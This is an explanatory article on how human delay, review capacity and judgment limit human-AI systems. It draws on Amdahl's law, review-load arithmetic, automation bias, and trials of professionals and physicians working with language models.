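# Human speed, attention and judgment as limits on combined human-AI systems

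## How a person can limit a human-AI system

Many AI systems in daily use work only with a person's help. A physician reads a scan alongside a diagnostic program's opinion. A programmer gives a task to an agent and then reads its output. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without an instruction for each step. One or more people and one or more AI systems that produce a result together form a composite system. This system should be judged by its joint result, because a very capable AI and a careful person can still work poorly together.

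An AI system can be copied, run around the clock and replaced by a better version next year. A person cannot, and so may hold the combined system to human speed, reading capacity and error rates. Work can wait for a person (delay), it can arrive faster than people can check it (review capacity), or a person can make the wrong call about it (judgment). People often call all three a "bottleneck", but they are worth separating because a change that eases one may not ease another. Adding a second reviewer, for example, doubles the amount of checking but does not make either reviewer more accurate.

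### Planner, reviewer, supervisor

The person's role determines which limit constrains the system. A planner decides what to do and in what order, and someone or something else carries it out. A reviewer checks AI output before it takes effect. A supervisor lets the system run and steps in only when an alarm sounds.

Engineers have drawn up finer scales than this for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, each named after the user's remaining job: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator is a planner in the full sense. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes this user as in charge of long-term planning, with an agent that helps on demand. A collaborator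 shares the planning with the agent, and a consultant only gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

An approver makes a decision only when the agent requests one, which happens when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that the user set beforehand. The approver therefore reviews only a small part of the work, and the agent does much of the selecting. The approver never sees an error that doesn't trigger a request.

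One person often holds several of these roles at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what the user of an agent has to do in a single session: pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check whether the agent's choices are accurate, judge whether its steps are safe, and foresee the consequences. Time spent on one of these tasks leaves less for the others.

### Delay

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and an AI can take over all but 10 of them. The human share, the fraction of the original working time that a person still has to do at human speed, is then 10%. If the AI does its part ten times as fast as the person did, 90 hours shrink to 9 and the job takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times faster than before. If the AI needs no time at all, the job still takes 10 hours. With h for the human share and k for the speed-up of the rest, the speed-up of the whole is

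S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

and it can never exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. Most of the benefit comes early. Raising k from 10 to 100 lifts the speed-up from 5.3 to 9.2, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds only another 0.7. By then the person accounts for nearly all of the elapsed time.

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, although the original paper (Amdahl, 1967) contains no equation. Amdahl, then at IBM, argued against building machines out of many processors side by side. About 40% of the instructions in production runs managed data. This "housekeeping" appeared to be sequential, meaning that one step had to finish before the next could start. Amdahl thought that special-purpose machines might halve the housekeeping but were unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that housekeeping would limit throughput to between five and seven times the sequential rate.

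The formula's assumptions can easily fail when the slow part is a person. It assumes, for example, that the person and the AI take turns, but someone who directs several agents can answer one while the others work. In the example, each job still needs 10 hours of that person's time, so a fully occupied person finishes a job every 10 hours, ten times the old rate, even with k at only 10. Overlap therefore brings the system to its ceiling at a lower k, but the ceiling for one person is still 1/h. More people can raise it if they can divide the decisions among them. Two people who split the 10 hours evenly can finish in 5, unless one has to wait for the other's decision before starting.

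The value of h can also change. If an AI takes over half of the person's remaining work, h falls to 5% and the ceiling doubles to 20, but with k at 10 the speed-up rises only from 5.3 to 6.9. The AI also creates work that the formula leaves out. The original 100 hours don't include writing instructions for the AI or checking its output, because nobody had to do either before. If these tasks add 10 hours while h is still 10%, the job takes 29 hours and the speed-up drops from 5.3 to 3.4.

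The most questionable assumption in Amdahl's law is that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported on three physics programs running on 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Their sequential parts made up 0.4 to 0.8% of the work, for which Amdahl's law allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The measured speed-ups were 1,016 to 1,021. They were higher because people who get a bigger machine give it a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, and the sequential parts (loading the program, starting up) hardly grow with it. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant instead of the problem size. If s′ is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine and p′ is the remainder, N processors give a speed-up of s′ + p′N, which grows without limit as N increases.

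This result is encouraging when applied to people. If someone spends one hour of a ten-hour day giving instructions, and an AI works at ten times human speed for the other nine, together they do 91 hours' worth of human work. At a hundred times human speed, they do 901 hours' worth. But this assumes that one hour of instructions is enough for 900 hours of work, just as it was for 90.

### Liang's novelty bottleneck

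Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that it is not enough for any job that contains something new. The paper, from March 2026, treats a task as a series of E small decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, in the sense that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, and for each of these the person has to say. The person also has to check the output, correct mistakes and break the job into pieces that an agent can handle, and Liang gives each of these activities a cost per decision as well. Human effort H is then

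H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's stand for checking, correcting and breaking up. Suppose the bracket comes to 0.3. A task of 1,000 decisions costs 300 units of human effort, and a task of 2,000 costs 600. An agent three times as good brings these down to 100 and 200, which is a large saving, but twice the task still costs twice the effort. Effort stops growing with the task only when the whole bracket is zero, so that no novel decision remains and there is nothing left to check, correct or break up. Liang finds no halfway stage in which effort grows, say, with the square root of the task.

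Liang argues that human checking has to grow in proportion to the length of a task because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in only 36.6% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so in 0.6%. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person has to check the 95% agent every 4 steps and the 99% agent every 22. The more accurate agent needs far fewer checks, but the number is still proportional to the length of the task.

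The result depends on five assumptions: the decisions are roughly independent and each takes a fixed amount of effort; each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction is constant; checking means inspecting the output; the person knows from the start what they want; and the agent does not learn during the task. Liang considers what happens when each assumption fails, and some of the failures matter a good deal. If one high-level instruction settles many later decisions, effort can grow more slowly than the task. If automated tests or formal proofs do the checking, the effort of checking can stop growing. If the agent learns during the task and the novel fraction falls in proportion to the time spent, the effort of giving instructions grows only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for the model to be wrong.

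This is a stylised model, and proportional effort follows from its first two assumptions rather than from data, as Liang acknowledges. In the simulations, effort grows almost exactly in proportion to task size in every configuration, but this only confirms that the algebra is right. Liang also cites outside evidence, including a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their own projects with AI tools than without. This is consistent with each decision taking a lot of effort. However, the trial used tools from early 2025 and did not measure how effort changes when a task doubles in size, which is the subject of the model. METR's follow-up ran into problems because developers refused to work without AI.

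Liang's comparison with Amdahl's law also partly conflicts with the paper's own model of teams. Liang calls the novel fraction an irreducible serial component, but the model divides the human effort among n people, who then have to coordinate. With the best team size, elapsed time grows only with the square root of the task's size, while total human effort stays proportional to it. So the model is better read as a claim about how many hours of human work a task needs than about how long the task takes.

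Liang accepts that for some jobs, such as chip design optimisation, the goal can be stated in a sentence and a machine can check the result, so human effort does not grow with the size of the job. Liang also accepts that ν shrinks over the years as novel work becomes routine. The disagreement with Gustafson is therefore about how much work is of this kind and how quickly other work is becoming like it. Neither question can be answered from the model.

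### Review capacity

A reviewer who has 300 minutes a day and needs 12 minutes per item can review 25 items a day. If 40 arrive each day, reviewing them all at that pace would take 480 minutes. The reviewer can keep to 12 minutes per item and let the queue grow by 15 items a day, which after four working weeks amounts to 300 items, or twelve days of work. Alternatively, the reviewer can cut the time to 7.5 minutes per item or let 15 items a day through unread.

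In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items in a period, L is the time each item needs at the required depth, and C is the review capacity, the reviewer time available at that depth. When the condition fails, reviewers can do only C/(VL) of the required checking, which is 62.5% in this case.

This limit is troublesome because it is hard to notice. Suppose 5% of items contain an error and a reviewer who takes the full 12 minutes on an item finds 60% of them. With 25 items a day, there are on average 1.25 errors, of which the reviewer finds 0.75 and misses 0.5. With 40 items a day, 15 of them unread, there are 2 errors, of which the reviewer still finds 0.75 but misses 1.25. The reviewer now misses two and a half times as many errors, but anyone who tracks only the number found will see no change.

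Cutting the time reviewers have for each item is even less visible. The best evidence Naito cites comes from patent offices, where examiners who are promoted get fewer hours for each application. After promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. This is good evidence that time per item matters in patent review, but it doesn't show how quality changes with time in other kinds of review. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity.

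Naito also argues that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity, and extra reviewers only delay that point. With a load that grows 30% a year and otherwise constant capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the load's growth helps far more than either measure.

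The mathematics is simple and correct, but Naito's premise covers only places where anyone may submit, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press connected the surge with AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes hospitals with a fixed staff because they control their own caseloads. A company that runs its own agents seems to be in the same position, since it can always start fewer of them, though it may not want to. The argument also excludes work that a machine can check.

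### Judgment

A reviewer with unlimited time can still make the result worse. Take 100 outputs from an AI that is right 80% of the time. The reviewer puts right 40% of the wrong ones (the catch rate, c) and changes 5% of the correct ones for the worse (the spoil rate, f). Of the 20 wrong outputs the reviewer rescues 8, and of the 80 correct ones loses 4, so the pair ends up at 84%. For an AI with accuracy a,

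joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

If the same reviewer checks 100 outputs from an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer corrects 2 of the 5 errors but, on average, makes 4.75 of the 95 correct outputs wrong. The pair is then right 92.25% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

| AI alone | AI with this reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | +8.5 points |
| 80% | 84% | +4 points |
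| 95% | 92.25% | −2.75 points |
| 99% | 94.45% | −4.55 points |

The reviewer corrects as many outputs as they spoil when the AI's accuracy is a = c/(c + f), where c is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. For this reviewer, the break-even accuracy is about 89%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors must spoil fewer than one correct output in 250 to improve the results. This reviewer spoils one in twenty, so the pair cannot exceed 95% accuracy however good the AI is.

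The same identity applies beyond human reviewers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) derives it for methods that override a majority vote: accuracy changes by the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases. The paper also notes that some overrides replace one wrong answer with another. Similarly, a reviewer who notices an error but gets the correction wrong does not improve accuracy.

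In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of the incorrect AI recommendations and adopted 81.6% of the correct ones, which gives a spoil rate of 18.4%. Joint accuracy was 66.1%. The formula implies that the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. This is almost exactly the break-even accuracy for such participants, 65.6%, at which their involvement neither raises nor lowers joint accuracy.

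A break-even figure is only a rough guide because it treats every error as equally harmful. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a spoiled output, as it does in a lot of medicine and security work, a reviewer who catches 40% of the AI's errors (c) and spoils 5% of its correct outputs (f) is worth having until the AI's accuracy reaches almost 99%.

The other reason is that c and f can change with the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical case studies and describes a "dominance trap", in which people become less ready to correct an AI that has a strong advantage. The catch rate then falls as the AI improves, so break-even comes earlier than a calculation with constant rates suggests. The paper also finds that a pair can outperform both the person and the AI alone, even when the person relies too much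 on the AI, provided the two tend to make mistakes on different cases. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the AI has a catch rate near zero, however competent they are in general.

### People as monitors

Automation bias is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to act on an automated system's wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). It lowers the catch rate. The underlying concern about human monitors goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on operators in process plants and cockpits.

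People's tendency to accept wrong AI advice varies between settings. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the AI had low confidence, people accepted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was correct and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which covers ten datasets, instead found that people relied on the AI too little. When the AI was correct and disagreed with the person, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), call workers who used a risk score to help decide which cases to screen in were more likely to override the score when it was badly miscalculated, although many of these overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information to go on, which probably explains why.

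Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Laboratory studies of vigilance had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

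Taking over is no easier. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again, and the plant is likely to be behaving strangely when they take over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called in by an alarm has no time to do this. Of the three roles, the supervisor's seems the least demanding, because it adds almost no delay and involves little reading, but Bainbridge argues that its demands come all at once. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because they rarely need anyone to step in.

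An operator cannot verify in real time that a plant's computer is following its rules, because the computer is there to decide faster than the operator and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". If operators must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where a better method exists. The computer's help can still make performance worse, as it did in a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge mentions, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

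## A trial with 500 professionals: better models, but no better joint work

Everyday use makes it hard to tell whether better AI leads to better joint work, because people choose their own tools and tasks. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, avoided this problem by assigning AI models to people at random. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked on tasks from their own profession, either with one of 13 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or without AI as a control group. Merali, an economist at Yale, registered the trial in advance, which leaves less room to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

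The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a procurement manager chooses between three steel suppliers for a $50 million construction bid and defends the choice in a memo. In another, a data analyst uses test results to decide whether an online grocer should change its checkout page. Five of the nine tasks needed only this kind of analysis and writing. The other four, which Merali calls agentic, also required outside documents or software, for instance to draw a Gantt chart or find figures in long reports by the International Monetary Fund. "Agentic" describes the tasks, since the models could do little besides chat and participants had to do the rest. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

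### What any AI added

Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. Base pay per minute rose by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24, and pay including bonuses rose by 146%, from $0.73 to $1.79.

These percentages overstate the gain because their starting figures come from regressions that adjust for profession and task, and describe one reference task rather than the whole control group. Without the adjustment, the grade rises from 3.61 to 4.17, base pay per minute by 50% and total pay per minute by 71%. The time people took fell much less than the rise in pay per minute would suggest. The control group took just under 27 minutes, and people with AI took about two minutes less, a difference that could be chance. Someone who finishes in five minutes earns $3 a minute, so a few very fast people can raise average pay per minute a lot while barely changing the average time.

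AI improved quality mostly on the analytical tasks, where it added 0.82 points. On the agentic tasks it added 0.27 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Better models, flat grades

Merali also finds that each year of model progress cut the time people took on a task by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task.

The quality of the joint work, however, did not improve with better models. People who worked with a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, clearly better than the 3.52 that people scored without AI. Merali also gave the analytical tasks directly to 11 of the models and had their first answers graded by the same standard. These answers improved by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and the best models averaged more than 6. People improved on the work of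 weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but with the strongest models, which scored 5 to 6 alone, the joint work was worse than what the model had produced by itself.

If this is right, the person's speed did not hold the system back, at least not entirely. The limit was on the quality of the work, and a model ten or a hundred times larger did not raise it.

The two halves of the contrast rest on different calculations, however. Merali estimates progress in two ways, by the model's release date and by its training compute:

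| | Per year of release date, people without AI included | Per tenfold training compute, AI users only |
|---|---|---|
| Time, all tasks | −8% (p ≈ 0.04) | −6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Assisted grade, analytical tasks | +0.38 points (p < 0.01) | −0.03 points (p ≈ 0.85) |
| Unaided model's grade, analytical tasks | not reported | +0.51 points (p < 0.01) |

The release-date method counts people without AI as having a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the difference between having an AI and having none. By this method, assisted quality rises along with speed. Among AI users only, quality is flat, and the fall in time could easily be due to chance. The claim that speed kept improving while quality did not therefore combines the speed result from the first analysis with the quality result from the second. Continued gains in speed are still likely, because Merali's earlier trial with translators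 had far more data and found them among AI users alone.

The flat line is also imprecise. It rests on 167 graded pieces of work, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.33 to +0.27 points per tenfold compute. A slope of 0.27 would be more than half the slope for the models alone, so the trial can't show that better models add nothing to assisted quality. It gives better evidence that assisted quality rose less than unaided quality, since the two slopes differ by 0.54 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.22. But the unaided slope is based on only 109 answers, about ten per model, so one or two unusual models could change it considerably. Chance probably also raised the highest averages a little. Merali's fitted line predicts a grade of 5.0, not 6, for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

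### Did people settle for a fixed standard?

Merali suggests that people work until the result meets a fixed standard and then stop. This explains the gains with weak models well, since a draft worth 3.5 is not good enough and people improve it. But it does not explain the losses with strong models well, because someone who stops once the work is good enough should hand in an answer worth 6 unchanged.

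Another explanation in the paper is that people can improve only work near their own level, and bring much better work down towards that level. This explanation attributes the limit to ability, whereas settling for a standard is a matter of effort. A larger bonus might persuade people to aim higher, but it would not help someone who cannot see why the model's version is better. The trial did not vary anything that would distinguish the two explanations.

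If a person corrects a constant 40% of the AI's errors and spoils a constant 5% of its correct answers, the pair still gains 0.55 points for every point the AI gains, even past the break-even accuracy. For the pair to stop improving, the person has to correct a smaller share of the errors or spoil a larger share of the correct answers as the model gets better. The comparison is loose because Merali's trial used grades, not right or wrong answers, but it suggests that a constant rate of human error is not enough to explain the trial's flat result.

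Perhaps many participants never saw an answer that would have scored 6. If so, the loss came from how they asked, and they may have done little to make the models' answers worse. The unaided models received the whole task, whereas a participant could ask about part of it, or describe it more vaguely, and write the rest alone. Participants rated their use of the AI at only 3.59 out of 5. Merali's website allowed monitoring of how people used the models, so comparing the models' replies with the submitted work could settle this, but the paper does not include such a comparison.

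The bonus is another possible explanation. It paid the same for a 5 as for a 7, so nobody had a financial reason to aim higher than 5. But the average was 4.35, and the strongest models' own answers would often have earned the bonus. Submitting them unchanged would have been the quickest and best-paid choice for participants who cared only about money. The threshold may explain why people did not reach 7, but not why so much work stayed below 5, unless people couldn't tell which work would qualify.

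Recruitment is a more serious worry. Most participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Merali rejected about 90% of applicants, and 79% of the remaining participants had at least three years' professional experience, but they reported their own salaries and skills. A person doing a one-off task for a fictional company may also care less about it than a consultant with a client. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a synthesis of experiments with generative AI, gives this concern some support. It found that people recruited through crowdwork sites gained less from AI than others did. As before, though, low effort doesn't explain the losses with the best models, because leaving a good answer alone takes less effort than changing it.

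The chat-only interface probably accounts for much of the poor result on agentic tasks, and Merali warns that the trial may underestimate current models on those tasks. The interface matters less for the analytical tasks, which need only text. But participants still had to move the task into the chat and the answer out of it, and they could lose information at either step.

Two theoretical papers offer another explanation based on effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who decides how much to spend on each project. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises joint output, because the worker can spend less time on each project and complete more of them. A worker who overrates the AI spends too little time on each project, so over some range a better AI lowers total output. A worker who underrates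 it keeps spending effort that is no longer needed, so output still rises, but slowly. In the model of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), an AI that becomes more proficient but remains unreliable can also reduce productivity by crowding out human effort. This happens only below a certain level of proficiency, and only if the returns to extra input diminish at an accelerating rate.

Withdrawn effort does not explain Merali's results well, because doing less to an answer worth 6 would have raised the final grade. Underrating the AI fits better, since people who underrate it keep working on answers that are already better than they could make them. In Qi and Wang's model, though, underrating the AI slows improvement without stopping it, and Merali's confidence interval is wide enough that slow improvement is a real possibility.

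### Translators did better with better models

A year earlier, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reported a similar trial with 300 professional translators and 1,800 short tasks, in which assisted grades did rise. The translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one text without help and then five more, either with one of 13 models or, in the control group, without AI. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators using a model finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7, or 0.18 standard deviations. The standard error of the rise in grades is 0.03, a fifth of that in the later trial, although the paper reports no adjustment for the same translator contributing several tasks.

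There is no sign that translators worked up to a fixed standard of their own, since their grades depended on the model they used. On the fitted line, translators using a model trained with 10²⁴ operations score 4.51, exactly the average for translators without AI, and those using a model trained with ten times as many score 4.77. Weak models added little or nothing to quality, and stronger ones added something.

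The two results conflict less than they seem to. A slope of 0.25 points lies just inside the consulting trial's confidence interval. But grades varied more in that trial, so 0.18 standard deviations would be about 0.31 points there, just outside the interval. The trials therefore probably do differ, but calling one result "rising" and the other "flat" could greatly overstate the difference.

If the difference is real, the most plausible reason is the kind of work. A translator can paste the entire task into the chat and compare the result with the original sentence by sentence. A memo about a skincare company's public relations crisis has no original to check against, and two experienced people may disagree about what it should contain. The translators also rated themselves more familiar with AI tools (4.15 out of 5, against 3.62 for the later group), and Merali excluded anyone whose unaided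 translation was not good enough.

The bonuses also differed. Translators needed a 6 to earn theirs, which gave them a reason to improve work that would already have earned the consultants' bonus. This supports the idea of a fixed standard, set partly by the employer. Online recruitment can hardly be the whole explanation, because the translators were recruited online too. However, they came from Freelancer and Fiverr, where people sell professional services, rather than from a site for research participants.

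Another possibility is that the models were not yet good enough at translation for human involvement to do harm. They were older, the largest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their compute spanned only slightly more than a hundredfold range. The translation paper gives no grades for unaided models, so it is unclear how much of their improvement carried over to the translators' work. It would be half if the models' grades rose by 0.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and all of it if they rose by 0.25.

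### Combinations compared with the better partner

Many experiments have tested whether a person and an AI do better together, but fewer have also measured the AI alone. Those that don't can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that measured the person, the AI and the combination. It converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a small-sample correction. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

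The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one experiment that produced both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

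Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. It may also matter that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. A person can still use a weaker AI for a second opinion, but when the AI is stronger, someone worse at the task decides whether to accept its answer. The same problem arises in trials with doctors. The statistics may exaggerate the loss slightly, because using the better of two noisy averages as the baseline tends to make the baseline too high.

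Task type mattered as well. The combination scored 0.27 below the better partner when people chose between fixed options, but 0.19 above it when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 results and could be chance. Merali's memos were creative work, so the losses with the strongest models look like an exception. They probably occurred because those models were far better than the participants, whereas people and AI performed about equally well on creative tasks in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues gathered for the 2026 synthesis. If so, combinations may lose their advantage in creative work as models improve.

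The 2024 results mostly concern older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, but the 2026 synthesis, which covers only generative AI, also found losses. The two analyses have almost no studies in common. The 2026 synthesis has 1,955 results from 420 papers, which show combinations 0.53 ahead of people alone. But only 171 of the results include the AI alone, and in those the combinations fall 0.35 short of the better partner. Without eight outlying experiments the shortfall is 0.20, still too large to be explained by chance. There had been some reason to expect the losses to disappear, because the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

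This is good evidence that the pattern also holds for language models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The synthesis also excludes unpublished work and preprints, and peer review takes time, so many of its experiments probably used models that are now well behind the best.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the loss to the design of the experiments. It re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds that the typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the combination was 0.12 ahead of the better partner, while in the others it was 0.17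 behind. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, where the combination was 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. An explanation may make people trust the AI more whether or not it is right, and without feedback they can't find out when it was wrong.

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the estimates with feedback are compatible with no gain, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it. But the idea applies directly to Merali's trial. Participants practised once with their model, and experts graded their work only after it was handed in, so someone with a very good model had little opportunity to learn that its answers were usually better than their own.

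Dividing the work may help more than teaching people to judge it. In almost all of the experiments from 2020 to 2023, the person and the AI both did the whole task and the person then chose. Only three experiments gave each partner separate parts in advance, and their average gain over the better partner, 0.22, was not statistically significant. In the 2026 synthesis, results were again better where people and AI split the work (p = 0.031), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, uncorrected for their number, and experimenters may have divided mainly the tasks that were easy to divide.

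## Physicians with AI advice: accepting errors and overruling correct answers

Merali's graders scored memos on a scale, which makes it hard to count how often people corrected a model's mistakes and how often they made good work worse. Both can be counted with medical questions that have one accepted answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own answers.

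Over the 736 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. But CORA alone was right more often than the physicians who used it, in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. This figure follows from the counts in the paper, which also show where the difference arose:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
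|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Chanda and colleagues measure reliance in disagreements where either the physician or CORA was right. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians who were wrong adopted CORA's correct answer, which they did in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). Relative self-reliance is how often physicians who were right kept their answer when CORA was wrong, which they did in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). A physician who always recognised the correct answer would score 100% on both.

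The catch rate is much lower than the relative self-reliance because it counts all 92 of CORA's errors, including 44 where the physician was also wrong. None of those 44 cases ended with a right answer. Physicians caught 31 of the 92 errors (34%). Their spoil rate was 10.4% (67 of 644). In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician kept a wrong answer when CORA's was right, and in the other six, the physician abandoned a right answer that matched CORA's.

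At these rates, the accuracy formula gives a break-even point of about 76%. CORA's accuracy was well above that, so the physicians' involvement lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. But if they had recognised the better answer in every disagreement, the pair would have reached 94%, 6.5 points more than CORA alone.

### Citations made wrong answers more convincing

Physicians followed CORA's advice more often when they thought its citations supported it. They adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases if they judged that at least one cited passage supported it, compared with 34.0% if they saw no support. But when CORA's advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 34.8% of cases (8 of 23) if they saw support, compared with 92.0% if they saw none.

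The 92% came more from a general reluctance to change answers than from good judgment. In the 75 disagreements where physicians saw no support and one side was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. The physicians ended up right in 40 of these cases, fewer than if they had always followed CORA. Where they did see support, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases and the physicians ended up right in 101. Overall, the physicians relied on CORA too little, even though they accepted some of its errors too easily.

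The drop to 35% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 23 decisions (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%) and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely to read a passage as supportive. The study did not test a version of CORA without citations, so it can't show whether citations help or harm overall. Some of the improvement may have come just from physicians reconsidering their answers.

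CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers. With GPT-5, the system scored 93.0% on the larger set that the questions came from. If physicians corrected its errors and changed its correct answers to wrong ones at the same rates as with Llama-4 Scout, physicians and system together would score about 86%, seven points below the system alone.

### Physicians with AI against AI alone

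Randomised trials had already found similar gaps with written answers. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 US physicians in late 2023, giving them an hour to work on up to six cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. For each case, the physicians had to list three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choose one and propose next steps. The graders did not know which group had written an answer.

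The same group then tested decisions about patient care in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians and five cases, published in a journal in 2025. This time GPT-4 helped. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, reports a gain of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2).

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six diagnostic cases in a different design. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the disagreements. One group of 27 physicians saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own, while the other group of 43 answered first and then pasted the case and their answers into the system.

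| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 519 s with AI, 565 s without |
| Patient care, 2025 | 6.5 points below the AI group | – | About equal to the AI group | 119 s longer with AI |
| Diagnosis, 2026 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87–90% | 631 s (AI first), 688 s (AI second) |

Goh and colleagues suspected that their physicians didn't know how to prompt GPT-4. The researchers had refined their own prompt before testing the model alone, whereas the physicians had to work out what to ask. Everett and colleagues' result supports this explanation, since their instructions did much of the prompting and the gain over working without AI was far larger. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Everett and colleagues' participants had more experience with generative AI, and the 75% comes from the first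 answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, not from a separate control group.

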